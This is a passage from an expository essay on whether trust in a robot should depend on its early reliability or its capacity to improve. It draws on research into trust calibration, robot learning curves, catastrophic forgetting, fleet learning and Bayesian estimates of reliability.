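# Should trust in a robot depend on how reliable it is at first or on how much it can improve?

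## Trust, reliability and the choice between a good start and later improvement

Anyone who gives work to a robot has to decide how far to trust it, and both how well it performs at first and how much it may improve are relevant. These considerations can conflict. A robot that learns may start badly but eventually outperform one with a fixed program that works well from the first day but never improves. The alternative to either robot is often a person, who may start well but then tire or lose interest.

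In May 2026 the robotics company Figure AI broadcast a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between its humanoid robots and a human intern. The intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots sorted 12,734, a gap of about 1.5 percent (Choi, 2026, *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot*). The intern was faster at first but slowed with fatigue and short breaks, and some viewers thought the robot might have won a longer contest. Choi's figures don't cover mistakes, and the contest didn't include a worker that gets better with practice.

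### Three workers

In an invented example, a fixed robot, a learning robot and a human worker each do the same kind of task 1,000 times, in ten blocks of 100. The learning robot improves because its software adjusts to experience, and the human gets worse because their effort drops. The table shows successes per 100 tasks.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
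| Fixed robot | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| Learning robot | 70 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 901 |
| Human | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 895 |

Only six successes in a thousand separate the best worker's total from the worst's. In the first block, the human does best, followed by the fixed robot and then the learning robot, but by the last block that order has reversed. The learning robot still has the lowest running total after nine blocks, with 804 successes to the fixed robot's 810 and the human's 813.

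### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the agent's failure could harm them. Earlier writers had called trust an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. It shapes a person's intention to rely on the machine, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Reliance means acting on that trust by following the machine's advice, handing it a task or leaving its work unchecked. An operator who trusts a machine may still leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

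How much people trust automation is a poor guide to how much they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlate the two and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a simulated multitasking exercise with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The type of subtask and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their general inclination to trust technology and their reported trust in this system did not. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the result agrees with the review.

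Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability on the task. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

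Reliability, trust and reliance can each change without the others. Suppose a supervisor oversees the learning robot but is away during the second block. The robot's reliability rises from 70 to 80 in 100, while her trust and her habit of checking every item stay the same. When she returns, a colleague praises the robot. Her trust rises, although the robot is no more reliable than before the praise and she still checks everything. Then a rush of orders leaves her no time to check, so her reliance increases although her trust does not. Calibration cannot change on its own because it is the match between trust and reliability, and it shifts whenever one of them changes without the other. Her trust may have been exactly right when reliability was 70 and too low once it reached 80, even though her trust had not changed.

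Trust therefore has to stay calibrated as capability changes. Lee and See call the degree to which it does so temporal specificity. A supervisor who judges the human correctly in the first block and never updates that judgement will overtrust the human by 13 points in the last. Doing the same with the learning robot leads to distrust, because the supervisor's judgement ends up 27 points too low.

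### Reliable at what, under what conditions, for how long

The statement "This robot is 90 percent reliable" is incomplete without a task, a time and a set of conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, adopts a definition of reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* cites an engineering version that defines reliability as the probability of such performance, and extends it to persons as well as machines. A narrower measure is more convenient for comparing workers task by task, namely the probability that an agent does a given task correctly under stated conditions at a stated time. The table gives reliability in this sense, in percent.

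A reliability figure is hard to interpret without the period or number of tasks it covers. For example, if a robot has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each task and its failures are independent, its chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

A claim about a robot's reliability needs to name the task, because a robot that is good at one task may lack related skills that a person would have. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, point out that a robot may be able to tutor a child but unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. People who see a robot use one skill tend to assume it has the others that accompany that skill in humans. The claim also needs to state the conditions, because a robot that sorts dry boxes in good light may fail on wet ones at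 dusk, so a reliability figure from the first setting does not apply to the second.

Even a complete statement of this kind leaves out whether the robot fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, for software agents that carry out tasks by themselves. It includes consistency from run to run, robustness to altered conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. For one of their measures, Rabanser and colleagues take the share *p* of repeated attempts at each task that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time on every task scores 0.16, while one that always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the other 30 percent scores 1. Both have the same success rate as the learning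 robot in its first block, but only with the second agent could a supervisor learn which tasks to assign elsewhere. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Early reliability is how reliable an agent is during its first period of use, which someone can estimate by counting successes. Capacity to improve is the agent's ability to become more reliable through experience, whether or not it has yet done so. A learning robot still in its crate has this capacity. Counting successes in the first block cannot reveal it, since a worse fixed robot would also produce 70. Lee and See distinguish performance (what a machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it) as bases of trust. An early record is information about performance. Until improvement appears in the record,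 belief in a capacity to improve has to rest largely on process, that is, on knowing that the machine learns and how.

### Trusting a robot and merely relying on it

Many philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a robot at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most think trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people respond to failure, since a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but a person who lets down someone's trust betrays them. She attributed the difference to the goodwill that people count on when they trust. Katherine Hawley attributed it to commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague, but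 this becomes a matter of trust only once the colleague has in some way committed to bringing the food.

A robot seems to be the wrong kind of thing to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists the components of trust as confidence, belief in competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive in the one trusted. Ryan argues that artificial intelligence can meet the first three but not the last two. A "rational" account of trust drops those two and requires only that the agent be expected to perform, which Ryan considers reliance rather than trust. Ryan also warns that calling machines trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who make and deploy them.

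Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, disagrees, arguing that people can trust objects in general. Climbers trust a rope when they stop thinking about whether it will hold. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but tests each foothold, and so does not trust it. Trust in this sense is a settled disposition not to question something. It goes beyond reliance but does not require the thing trusted to have motives. Ordinary speech supports this view, since, as Viehoff (2023) observes, people readily say that they do not trust their vacuum robot to clean the flat properly. Nguyen and Ryan disagree less than it may seem, because Nguyen does not hold that a rope can be to blame, and offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the interpersonal form that Ryan has in mind.

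Trust is more complicated with social robots, which people often treat as companions. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, accepts that people form attitudes of trust towards them but notes that a robot's friendly behaviour, unlike a person's, is not evidence of a cooperative attitude. People therefore need to support their trust with a separate judgement about the robot's reliability as a product. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because the robots could cause harm and it is difficult to assign responsibility for it.

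Whether Ryan or Nguyen is right, the supervisor has to decide how far to rely on each worker, and if Nguyen is right, she also has to decide when to stop questioning. Both decisions depend on how often the worker succeeds now and how often it will succeed later. In Nguyen's example of an old climbing rope, the climber similarly needs to know whether that particular rope will still hold after its history of use and abuse, which can't be determined from the maker's intentions. Lee and See's definition doesn't require the trusted party to have motives or be capable of betrayal, so it suits both robots and humans. It comes close to what Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other will do the job.

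Philosophers also recognise "therapeutic" trust, which aims at improvement rather than relying on present performance. Parents may lend a teenager the car, believing that the teenager may well abuse the favour but hoping that their trust will in time lead to more responsible conduct. Giving work to a robot that still fails 30 times in 100 is similar, except that the teenager is supposed to respond to the parents' trust, whereas the robot needs only experience, which a supervisor can provide without any confidence in the robot.

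### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Trusting a person with a task means counting on them to be both able and willing to do it. A bookkeeper, for example, can be accurate but dishonest. Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether people make this distinction for robots. They recruited 798 adults online and kept the answers of 759. Each participant read a short story about a robot in a job such as airport security, rated the robot, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one version, the robot went from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to completing it all 10 times. In another, it dropped from 7 to 4. Changes in the ratings fell into two groups, which they call capacity trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (ethical, sincere).

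People did not fully separate these qualities. Evidence about one also moved ratings of the others, and changes meant to affect perceived capability or sincerity had little effect. People were also responding to a few written sentences, with no robot present. Still, the spillover deserves attention in a machine that improves, because people may take a rise from 70 successes to 97 as a sign of honesty when it is evidence only of skill.

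The choice between a good start and later improvement is mainly a question about competence, and all the figures in the table measure competence at one task. Willingness becomes relevant with the human, whose fall from 95 to 82 could be due to tiredness or to no longer trying.

### Three questions about the same workers

People who ask which worker deserves more trust may be asking what to believe about the next task, what to expect over the whole period, or who should get the work. These questions can have different answers, even for someone who knows every number in the table.

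Before the fifth block, the human has the best record, with 374 successes against 360 for the fixed robot and 326 for the learning robot. But the learning robot is now the most likely to get the next task right, at 93 percent against 91 for the human and 90 for the fixed robot. Past totals do not measure reliability at a given moment. Over all ten blocks, the expected totals are nearly equal, but over the remaining six the learning robot is well ahead, with 575 expected successes against 540 for the fixed robot and 521 for the human. An expected total therefore means little without a stated horizon, the number of future tasks for which the choice is being made.

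How the supervisor should assign the work depends on the forecast, how much harm a failure would do, whether someone can catch it in time, and whether she can change her mind later. Her choice may also change the success rates she is forecasting. Suppose she plans to use the human for the first four blocks and the learning robot for the last six. If the robot can learn by watching the human, and so starts the fifth block at 93, the plan yields 949 successes, far more than any worker achieves alone. If the robot learns only by doing the work, it starts at 70 and improves from there, and the plan yields 888, fewer than any of the three workers achieves alone.

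## How learning components change a robot's reliability over its life

A learning component is a part of a system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In robots that handle objects, it is often the policy, the software that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A learning component improves the learning robot in the example from 70 successes per 100 to 97, but it can also leave a robot's reliability unchanged or reduce it.

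### Frozen, updated and continually learning components

A manufacturer can train a component and then freeze it before the robot goes to work, and the fixed robot may well contain such a component. The robot's row of 90s assumes that neither the robot nor its work changes. Suppose it succeeds with 95 percent of dry boxes and 45 percent of wet ones. If one box in ten is wet, its reliability is 90 percent. If a rainy season makes three in ten wet, its reliability falls to 80 percent, although the robot itself has not changed. An agent is called stationary if its reliability does not change over the period considered, so a frozen robot is not necessarily stationary.

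With periodic updates, the robot uses one version of the learning component while its makers collect data, train a new version and install it. Reliability stays steady between updates if the surroundings and hardware don't change, but it may rise or fall suddenly with a new version, so earlier tests may no longer apply. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used periodic updates to improve robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. They gathered a batch of attempts, retrained the policy on it, and used the new policy to gather more.

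A component that keeps learning in use can change from one task to the next, so a count of successes gives only its average reliability over those tasks. The learning robot's 80 successes in the second block could mean that it was 80 percent reliable throughout, or that it improved steadily from 75 to 85 percent. In the first case, the supervisor would expect 80 percent reliability on the next task, and in the second, about 85 percent.

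*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that practised the same task while servers trained a shared policy and sent new versions to the robots during the working day. At any moment, two robots could be running different versions. More frequent updates did not always improve performance. In runs with 16 robots packing a phone into its box, the success rate was 86.7 percent with a new version every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0 percent with one every 100 steps and 80.0 percent with one every 1,500.

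A robot with a frozen policy can also have other parts that change. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes a simulated robot whose policy stayed frozen while the robot built up a memory of its trials. On a block-sorting task, it succeeded in 61 percent of its deployment trials but did worse towards the end. In later tests that started with that accumulated memory, it succeeded in only 6 percent. A buyer who is told that "the model is frozen" should ask whether other parts of the robot still change.

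### What raises reliability, and how fast

Variety in the training data helps more than repetition. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes policies trained on different subsets of over 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then tested with objects and in places left out of the training. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of different objects and places, while extra demonstrations with the same object or in the same place soon stopped helping. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place, were enough for about 90 percent success in new places with new objects. A robot that sorts the same dry boxes all year gets little variety in its data, so its record on those boxes is weak evidence of how well it would handle wet ones.

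User corrections give a robot examples of what to do where it goes wrong, which ordinary practice may lack. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators took over when they judged it necessary, and training on these interventions raised average success across five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 percent. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but unlikely to fix everything. Interventions disrupt the task, even experts vary in how well they intervene, and corrections do little to improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. They therefore combined corrections with the robot's own attempts, which people marked as successes or failures.

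A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. Often the failure rate follows a power law,

F(N) = F₁ · (N/N₁)^(−α),

where F₁ is the failure rate after N₁ examples and α says how quickly failures fall as the number of examples N grows. Suppose a robot fails 30 percent of the time after 100 examples and α is 0.5. Quadrupling the data then halves the failures, to 15 percent after 400 examples, 7.5 percent after 1,600 and 3.75 percent after 6,400. The first 300 extra examples prevent 15 failures per 100 tasks, and the last 4,800 prevent fewer than four.

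The exponent depends heavily on the task. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, fitted such curves to a simulated arm that learned from demonstrations to push a peg into a hole. They found that α was 0.72 with 10 millimetres of clearance, 0.49 with 6 millimetres and 0.19 with 4 millimetres. By these figures, halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 38 times as many at 4. As the clearance approached 2.35 millimetres, the number of demonstrations needed for any given success rate grew without limit. Adding a wrist camera or using a better teacher moved this threshold, but more data could not. The exponents are rough because each point on the curves comes from a single training run. Still, a robot may stop improving because of its sensors, and in that case its supervisor gains nothing by waiting longer.

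Forecasting from a short part of a learning curve is risky. The learning robot's failures per block are 30, 20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3. Someone who fitted a power law to the first two blocks, using the block number as the amount of experience, would get an exponent of about 0.6 and expect 8 failures in the tenth block, where there are 3. Someone who extended the first drop in a straight line would expect no failures from the fourth block on, but there are 10 in that block alone.

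A learner can even get worse with more training data, which most researchers do not expect. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) collects such cases, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from ordinary classification problems, contains more of them than earlier work had suggested. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the known laws for robots mostly describe training before deployment, or extra computation during a single attempt. They do not directly describe a deployed robot that turns experience into lasting skills and then meets a new task.

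### Drift, bad feedback and forgetting

Drift is a gradual change in the agent or its surroundings that makes the agent's past record a worse guide to its future performance. The rainy season is drift in the surroundings, and a robot that learns from wet boxes may recover from it where one that no longer learns cannot. But learning can also cause drift. Amin and colleagues found that starting every round of retraining from the same pre-trained model, instead of from the previous round's policy, helped avoid drift over several rounds.

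A robot that learns from people also learns their mistakes. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot taught a packaging job through remote-controlled demonstrations. Because of connection delays, the scene had sometimes changed before the operators saw it, so they over-corrected, and their demonstrations were less smooth and less like the intended behaviour. The final success rates fell short of expectations, though the paper also lists several other difficulties.

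Corrections can also come from too narrow a range of robots and operators. When the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learned from one operator's interventions on one robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3 to 1.7 percent on two robots that had supplied no data. With interventions from four robots, it rose to 80 percent. The paper suggests that the drop may have occurred because the policy was fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one person's habits.

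Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when training on new ones overwrites them. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught real robot arms one task after another using a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements. After five single-arm tasks, the model scored 85 out of 100 on the last one but only 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Its scores on the four earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 81 points since it learned them. With replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, the model averaged 97.2 over all five tasks. Keeping 2 percent of the old recordings was enough to prevent any average loss.

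The tests in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), all in simulation, also support this, although the paper seems to contradict it. Large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when they replayed a fifth of the old data. When they replayed 2 percent, they lost 10 to 20 percentage points, while smaller models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. Without any replay, even the large models lost about 70 points or more on one set of tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests underestimate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. They may be right, but in both studies the amount of forgetting depended mainly on whether the robot kept practising its old tasks. The models tested in simulation could also regain lost skills after a little retraining, though this helps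 a maker more than a user who needs the old skill immediately.

### Five sessions with a robot that forgets

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with ordinary users. Sixty university students each taught a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, to recognise 25 household objects, five in each of five sessions. On average 25 days passed between a student's first and last session. Students put an object in front of the robot's camera, typed a name on a tablet and saved as many images as they liked. They then asked the robot to point to objects on the table, choosing whether to test it on new objects or old ones.

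Each student worked with a robot that used one of three learning methods, with 20 students per method. Fine-tuning trained the recognition network only on the current session's objects, which overwrote what it had learned about earlier ones. Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL) summarised each object by a few typical points and kept the old summaries unchanged when it learned new objects. Joint training stored every image and retrained on all of them each time. After each session, the students rated their trust in the robot on six items. The trust scores given here are averages of those items on a scale from 1 to 5. The percentages of objects found are approximate.

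| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: objects found | 50% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning: trust | 2.52 | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| CBCL: objects found | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CBCL: trust | 3.07 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| Joint training: objects found | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Joint training: trust | 2.85 | 2.99 | 2.49 | 2.41 | 2.61 |

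Trust in the fine-tuned robot, which forgot earlier objects, fell by a full point, and its ratings in every later session differed significantly from those in the first. With CBCL, only the fourth session differed significantly from the first, and with joint training none did. The drop within the fine-tuning group is better evidence that forgetting reduces trust than the gap between groups, because the fine-tuning group already gave lower ratings than the CBCL group in the first session, when the robot had no earlier session to forget. The students also chose their own tests, and many later tested the fine-tuned robot mostly on new objects, which it could still recognise, so it seemed more reliable than it was.

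All three robots learned, but none became more reliable at finding the objects that people asked for. The CBCL robot found about half of them whether it had been taught five objects or 25, and trust did not rise with the number of objects. CBCL and joint training had scored above 90 percent on prepared data or with researchers as teachers, but the students gave the robot only four or five images of each object on average. Ayub and colleagues conclude that how a user teaches such a robot strongly affects its performance.

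### Faulty updates, worn parts and two curves

An update can fail even when the new version is good. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, and their template for changes over time separates the question of whether the agreed change is adequate from whether engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. A better policy installed with the wrong camera settings would be an adequate change deployed incorrectly. Some faults raise no error. When a robot's control program crashes and restarts, it may receive a movement computed for an image sent before the crash. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels and discards these movements, because they would otherwise add mismatched images and movements to the training data.

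Reliability engineers describe hardware failures with the bathtub curve, a plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high while parts with manufacturing defects fail, settles at a low and fairly flat level, and climbs again as bearings, cables and batteries wear out. A common formula for each phase is the Weibull failure rate, h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), where t is age and λ sets the time scale. The rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1.

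Software fails when a situation exposes a fault in the program, not because it wears out, and failures become rarer if programmers remove the faults they find. Reliability-growth curves describe this process. In a simple model, the expected number of failures by time t is a·t^b, with b below 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, with time in hours, ten failures are expected in the first 100 hours and ten more in the next 300. The gains diminish as they do in a learning curve, but the model assumes that a repair leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Retraining a policy can change its behaviour in every situation, so an update that fixes a new problem may also make the robot lose an old skill.

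A learning robot can improve while its hardware wears out, so its record may not show why its reliability changed. The learning robot's rise from 70 to 80 might be partly due to a technician replacing a defective gripper, and a later decline might come from worn joints even while the policy was still improving. During one working day with 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* recorded 30 faults, of which 19 began in computers or networks and nine in hardware, with the hardware faults affecting only six robots. One day is too short to show the effects of learning or wear over time, but the count illustrates how a hardware problem such as a worn joint stays with one robot, whereas a whole fleet can share an improved policy.

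### Gains and losses in deployment

Since 2025 several groups have measured how much robots improve by learning from their own work. Amin and colleagues more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round of retraining and rose to about twice the starting level only after the second. *HELP* (2026) reports that on three tasks the first round made the robot succeed more often but work more slowly, and the next round improved both success rate and speed. A supervisor who cancelled such a programme after one disappointing round could be making a mistake, although she could not know that from the first round alone.

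*Learning from Fleet Experience* has the most detailed figures. After the phase with human corrections, the robots practised without further demonstrations, while people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The policy then trained on successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resembled the run-up to a failure. Average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent. The success rate on each task rests on 120 trials by two robots that had contributed no data. In phone packaging, everything depended on how many robots took part:

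| Robots contributing data | None (starting policy) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 79.2% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. Failures in 120 trials fell from 59 with four robots to 2 with 96, roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the fleet. Each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets supplied both more data and more varied data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A run of seven or eight hours is also weak evidence of how reliable a robot will be in its second year.

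### Hard cases for the idea of a capacity to improve

A robot with a learning component may never receive any data, perhaps because its owner has switched off recording or because nobody marks its attempts as successes or failures. It still has a capacity to improve, just as a person who never practises the piano may still be able to learn it. But its expected improvement is zero, and a supervisor who plans around the capacity will be disappointed. The phone-packing robots also show that improvement depends on conditions, because the same method helped with 96 robots and did harm with eight. Saying that a robot can improve is therefore incomplete, like saying that it is 90 percent reliable, unless the claim specifies the task, the kind and amount of data, and who will supply the data.

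A robot can also get better on average while getting worse at a rare kind of task. Suppose that five of every 100 tasks involve fragile parcels. In the first block, the learning robot succeeds with 66 of the 95 ordinary parcels and four of the five fragile ones, for a total of 70. In the last block, it succeeds with all 95 ordinary parcels but only two fragile ones, for a total of 97. These totals match the table, but the robot has become worse at the work where failure may matter most. Large changes on single tasks can be hard to see in a real average too. When Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on five tasks together, it scored 82.6 on average, against 86.9 for policies trained on one task each. Yet on one task the joint policy scored 33.3 where the single-task policy scored 100, and on another it scored 92 where the single-task policy scored 52. It seems best to say that the parcel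 robot has a capacity to improve with ordinary parcels but has shown none with fragile ones. A robot's overall capacity to improve is always relative to the mix of tasks and to how much each kind of failure matters.

If the manufacturer of the fixed robot writes and installs a better program, the robot becomes more reliable, but it has not learned from experience, so it has shown no capacity to improve. The two test robots in the fleet study are an intermediate case. They benefited from experience, but all of it came from other robots, and servers and engineers did the training. In their case, the capacity to improve belongs to a larger system that includes the fleet, the operators and the company. The owner of a single machine can lose the benefit of that system when the company ends support or the network connection fails, even if the machine itself is unchanged. The maker's record with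 earlier updates may therefore be better evidence of future improvement than anything about the individual robot.

### What would show that the capacity is real

A robot's ability to learn is weak evidence that it will become more reliable. In the phone-packaging runs with 16 robots, training raised success from 79.2 to 86.7 percent. Without the step that picked out moments relevant to past failures, success instead fell to 64.2 percent, even though the robots still collected data and trained on their own successes. All of Ayub and colleagues' robots also learned, but they did not find a larger share of what people asked for.

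Better evidence is a rise in measured reliability on tasks that the training did not include, if the rise is too large to be easily explained by luck. If the learning robot's reliability had not changed, about one pair of blocks in ten would still show a gap as large as that between 70 and 80 successes by chance. Fewer than one pair in a hundred would show a gap as large as that between 70 and 86. So the supervisor has only weak evidence of improvement after the second block, but good evidence after the third.

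She would still not know whether learning caused the improvement, because the parcels may have become easier or a technician may have fixed the gripper. She could find out by comparing the robot with a frozen copy that works on matched tasks over the same period. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* uses such a comparison, with the same sequence of 100 trials for the learning version and the frozen one. Tests on robots that supplied no data, as in the fleet study, help to show that the policy has not merely adapted to one machine.

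Old and rare tasks need separate checks. Zhu and colleagues use two measures that a buyer could ask for. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on earlier tasks since the robot first learned them. It was −81 points without replay and +1.5 with replay. Forward transfer compares the score on each new task with that of a policy trained only on that task. In their experiments, the robot without replay had a good forward transfer of +11.6, so a demonstration of how quickly it learned new tasks would have looked impressive.

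A robot's past improvement does not guarantee that it will keep improving. The learning robot scores 97 in each of its last three blocks, and the supervisor cannot tell from those scores whether it has run out of useful data, has reached the limit of its sensors, or is still learning while wear in its joints cancels the gains. The supervisor could test these explanations in turn by giving the robot new data, fitting a better camera, and having a technician service it.

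## What an early record proves, and what remains of it after a change

An early record is easiest to interpret when the robot's reliability doesn't change. If that is true of the fixed robot, every task it attempts is evidence about the same success rate, and the supervisor can pool the results. Even then, a short record proves less than it seems to. Any change in the robot or its work makes the record less useful.

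### What twenty successes show

A person treats a series of results as exchangeable if she gives every ordering of the same successes and failures the same probability. Her predictions then depend only on how many successes and failures there have been. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the series could go on indefinitely, she must predict it as if every trial had the same unknown chance of success.

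That suits the fixed robot but not the other two workers, because their totals don't show that their performance rose or fell. One way to take the order of results into account is to give recent ones more weight.

For exchangeable results, the standard method is the Beta-Binomial update. Before seeing any results, the supervisor describes her opinion with a beta distribution, called her prior. This is a curve over reliabilities *r* from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to r^(a−1) · (1−r)^(b−1). At reliability *r*, the probability of *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to r^s · (1−r)^f. By Bayes's rule, she multiplies the two, which gives another beta distribution with a + s in place of *a* and b + f in place of *b*. Its mean, (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), is both the expected reliability and the probability that the next task succeeds.

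With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so every reliability is equally likely at the outset. Suppose a new robot succeeds at all of its first 20 tasks. The parameters become 21 and 1, and the expected reliability is 21/22, or about 95 percent. The probability that the true reliability is below some value L is now L²¹. Setting this to 5 percent gives L = 0.05^(1/21), or about 87 percent, so the supervisor can be 95 percent sure only that the robot's reliability is above about 87 percent. A robot only as reliable as the fixed one would succeed at all of its first 20 tasks about 12 percent of the time.

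The prior matters a good deal when the record is this short. If the supervisor had started with a = 9 and b = 1, based on experience with similar robots, the same 20 successes would give an expected reliability of about 97 percent and a lower bound of about 90 percent. After 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, the expected reliabilities under the two priors differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

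Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a version of this update to model people's trust in a robot whose reliability is constant. In their model a failure can count for more than a success, as it does for most people. In one of their illustrations, each success adds 20 to *a* and each failure adds 50 to *b*. With those weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time would settle at about 78 percent. Under this update, trust matches the robot's reliability in the long run only if successes and failures have equal weight.

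### Rare failures

If a robot fails at a rate *q*, its chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/n. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This limit is 15 percent for 20 trials (the exact figure is 13.9), 3 percent for 100 and 0.3 percent for 1,000.

This is good enough for dropped parcels but not for failures that are rare and serious. Suppose a robot flings a parcel into a walkway once in 1,000 tasks, on average. The chance that it won't do so is 98 percent over its first 20 tasks, 90 percent over its first block, and 37 percent over all ten blocks. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the supervisor would need to see about 3,000 tasks without such a failure, three times as many as each worker does in the whole example.

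For cars, the test mileage required is impractically large. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a fatal event could still be about 275 times as dangerous as a human driver. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a fatal event. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

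### The argument from early reliability

Someone who trusts a robot because of its first weeks is arguing, roughly, that its record is good, that the tasks in that record are a fair sample of the work to come, and that neither the robot nor the task will change. They conclude that the robot will stay about as reliable as it has been.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide objections to such an argument into rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. A run of recent failures would be a rebutting defeater. The problems below mostly undercut the argument, so they can apply to a robot that has never failed.

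Whether a record is good depends on who decides what counts as a success. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the reconstruction depends on their model. The same problem arises when a minder steps in whenever a robot's grip on a parcel looks loose. Counting every rescued parcel as a success overstates the robot's reliability, while counting them all as failures may understate it.

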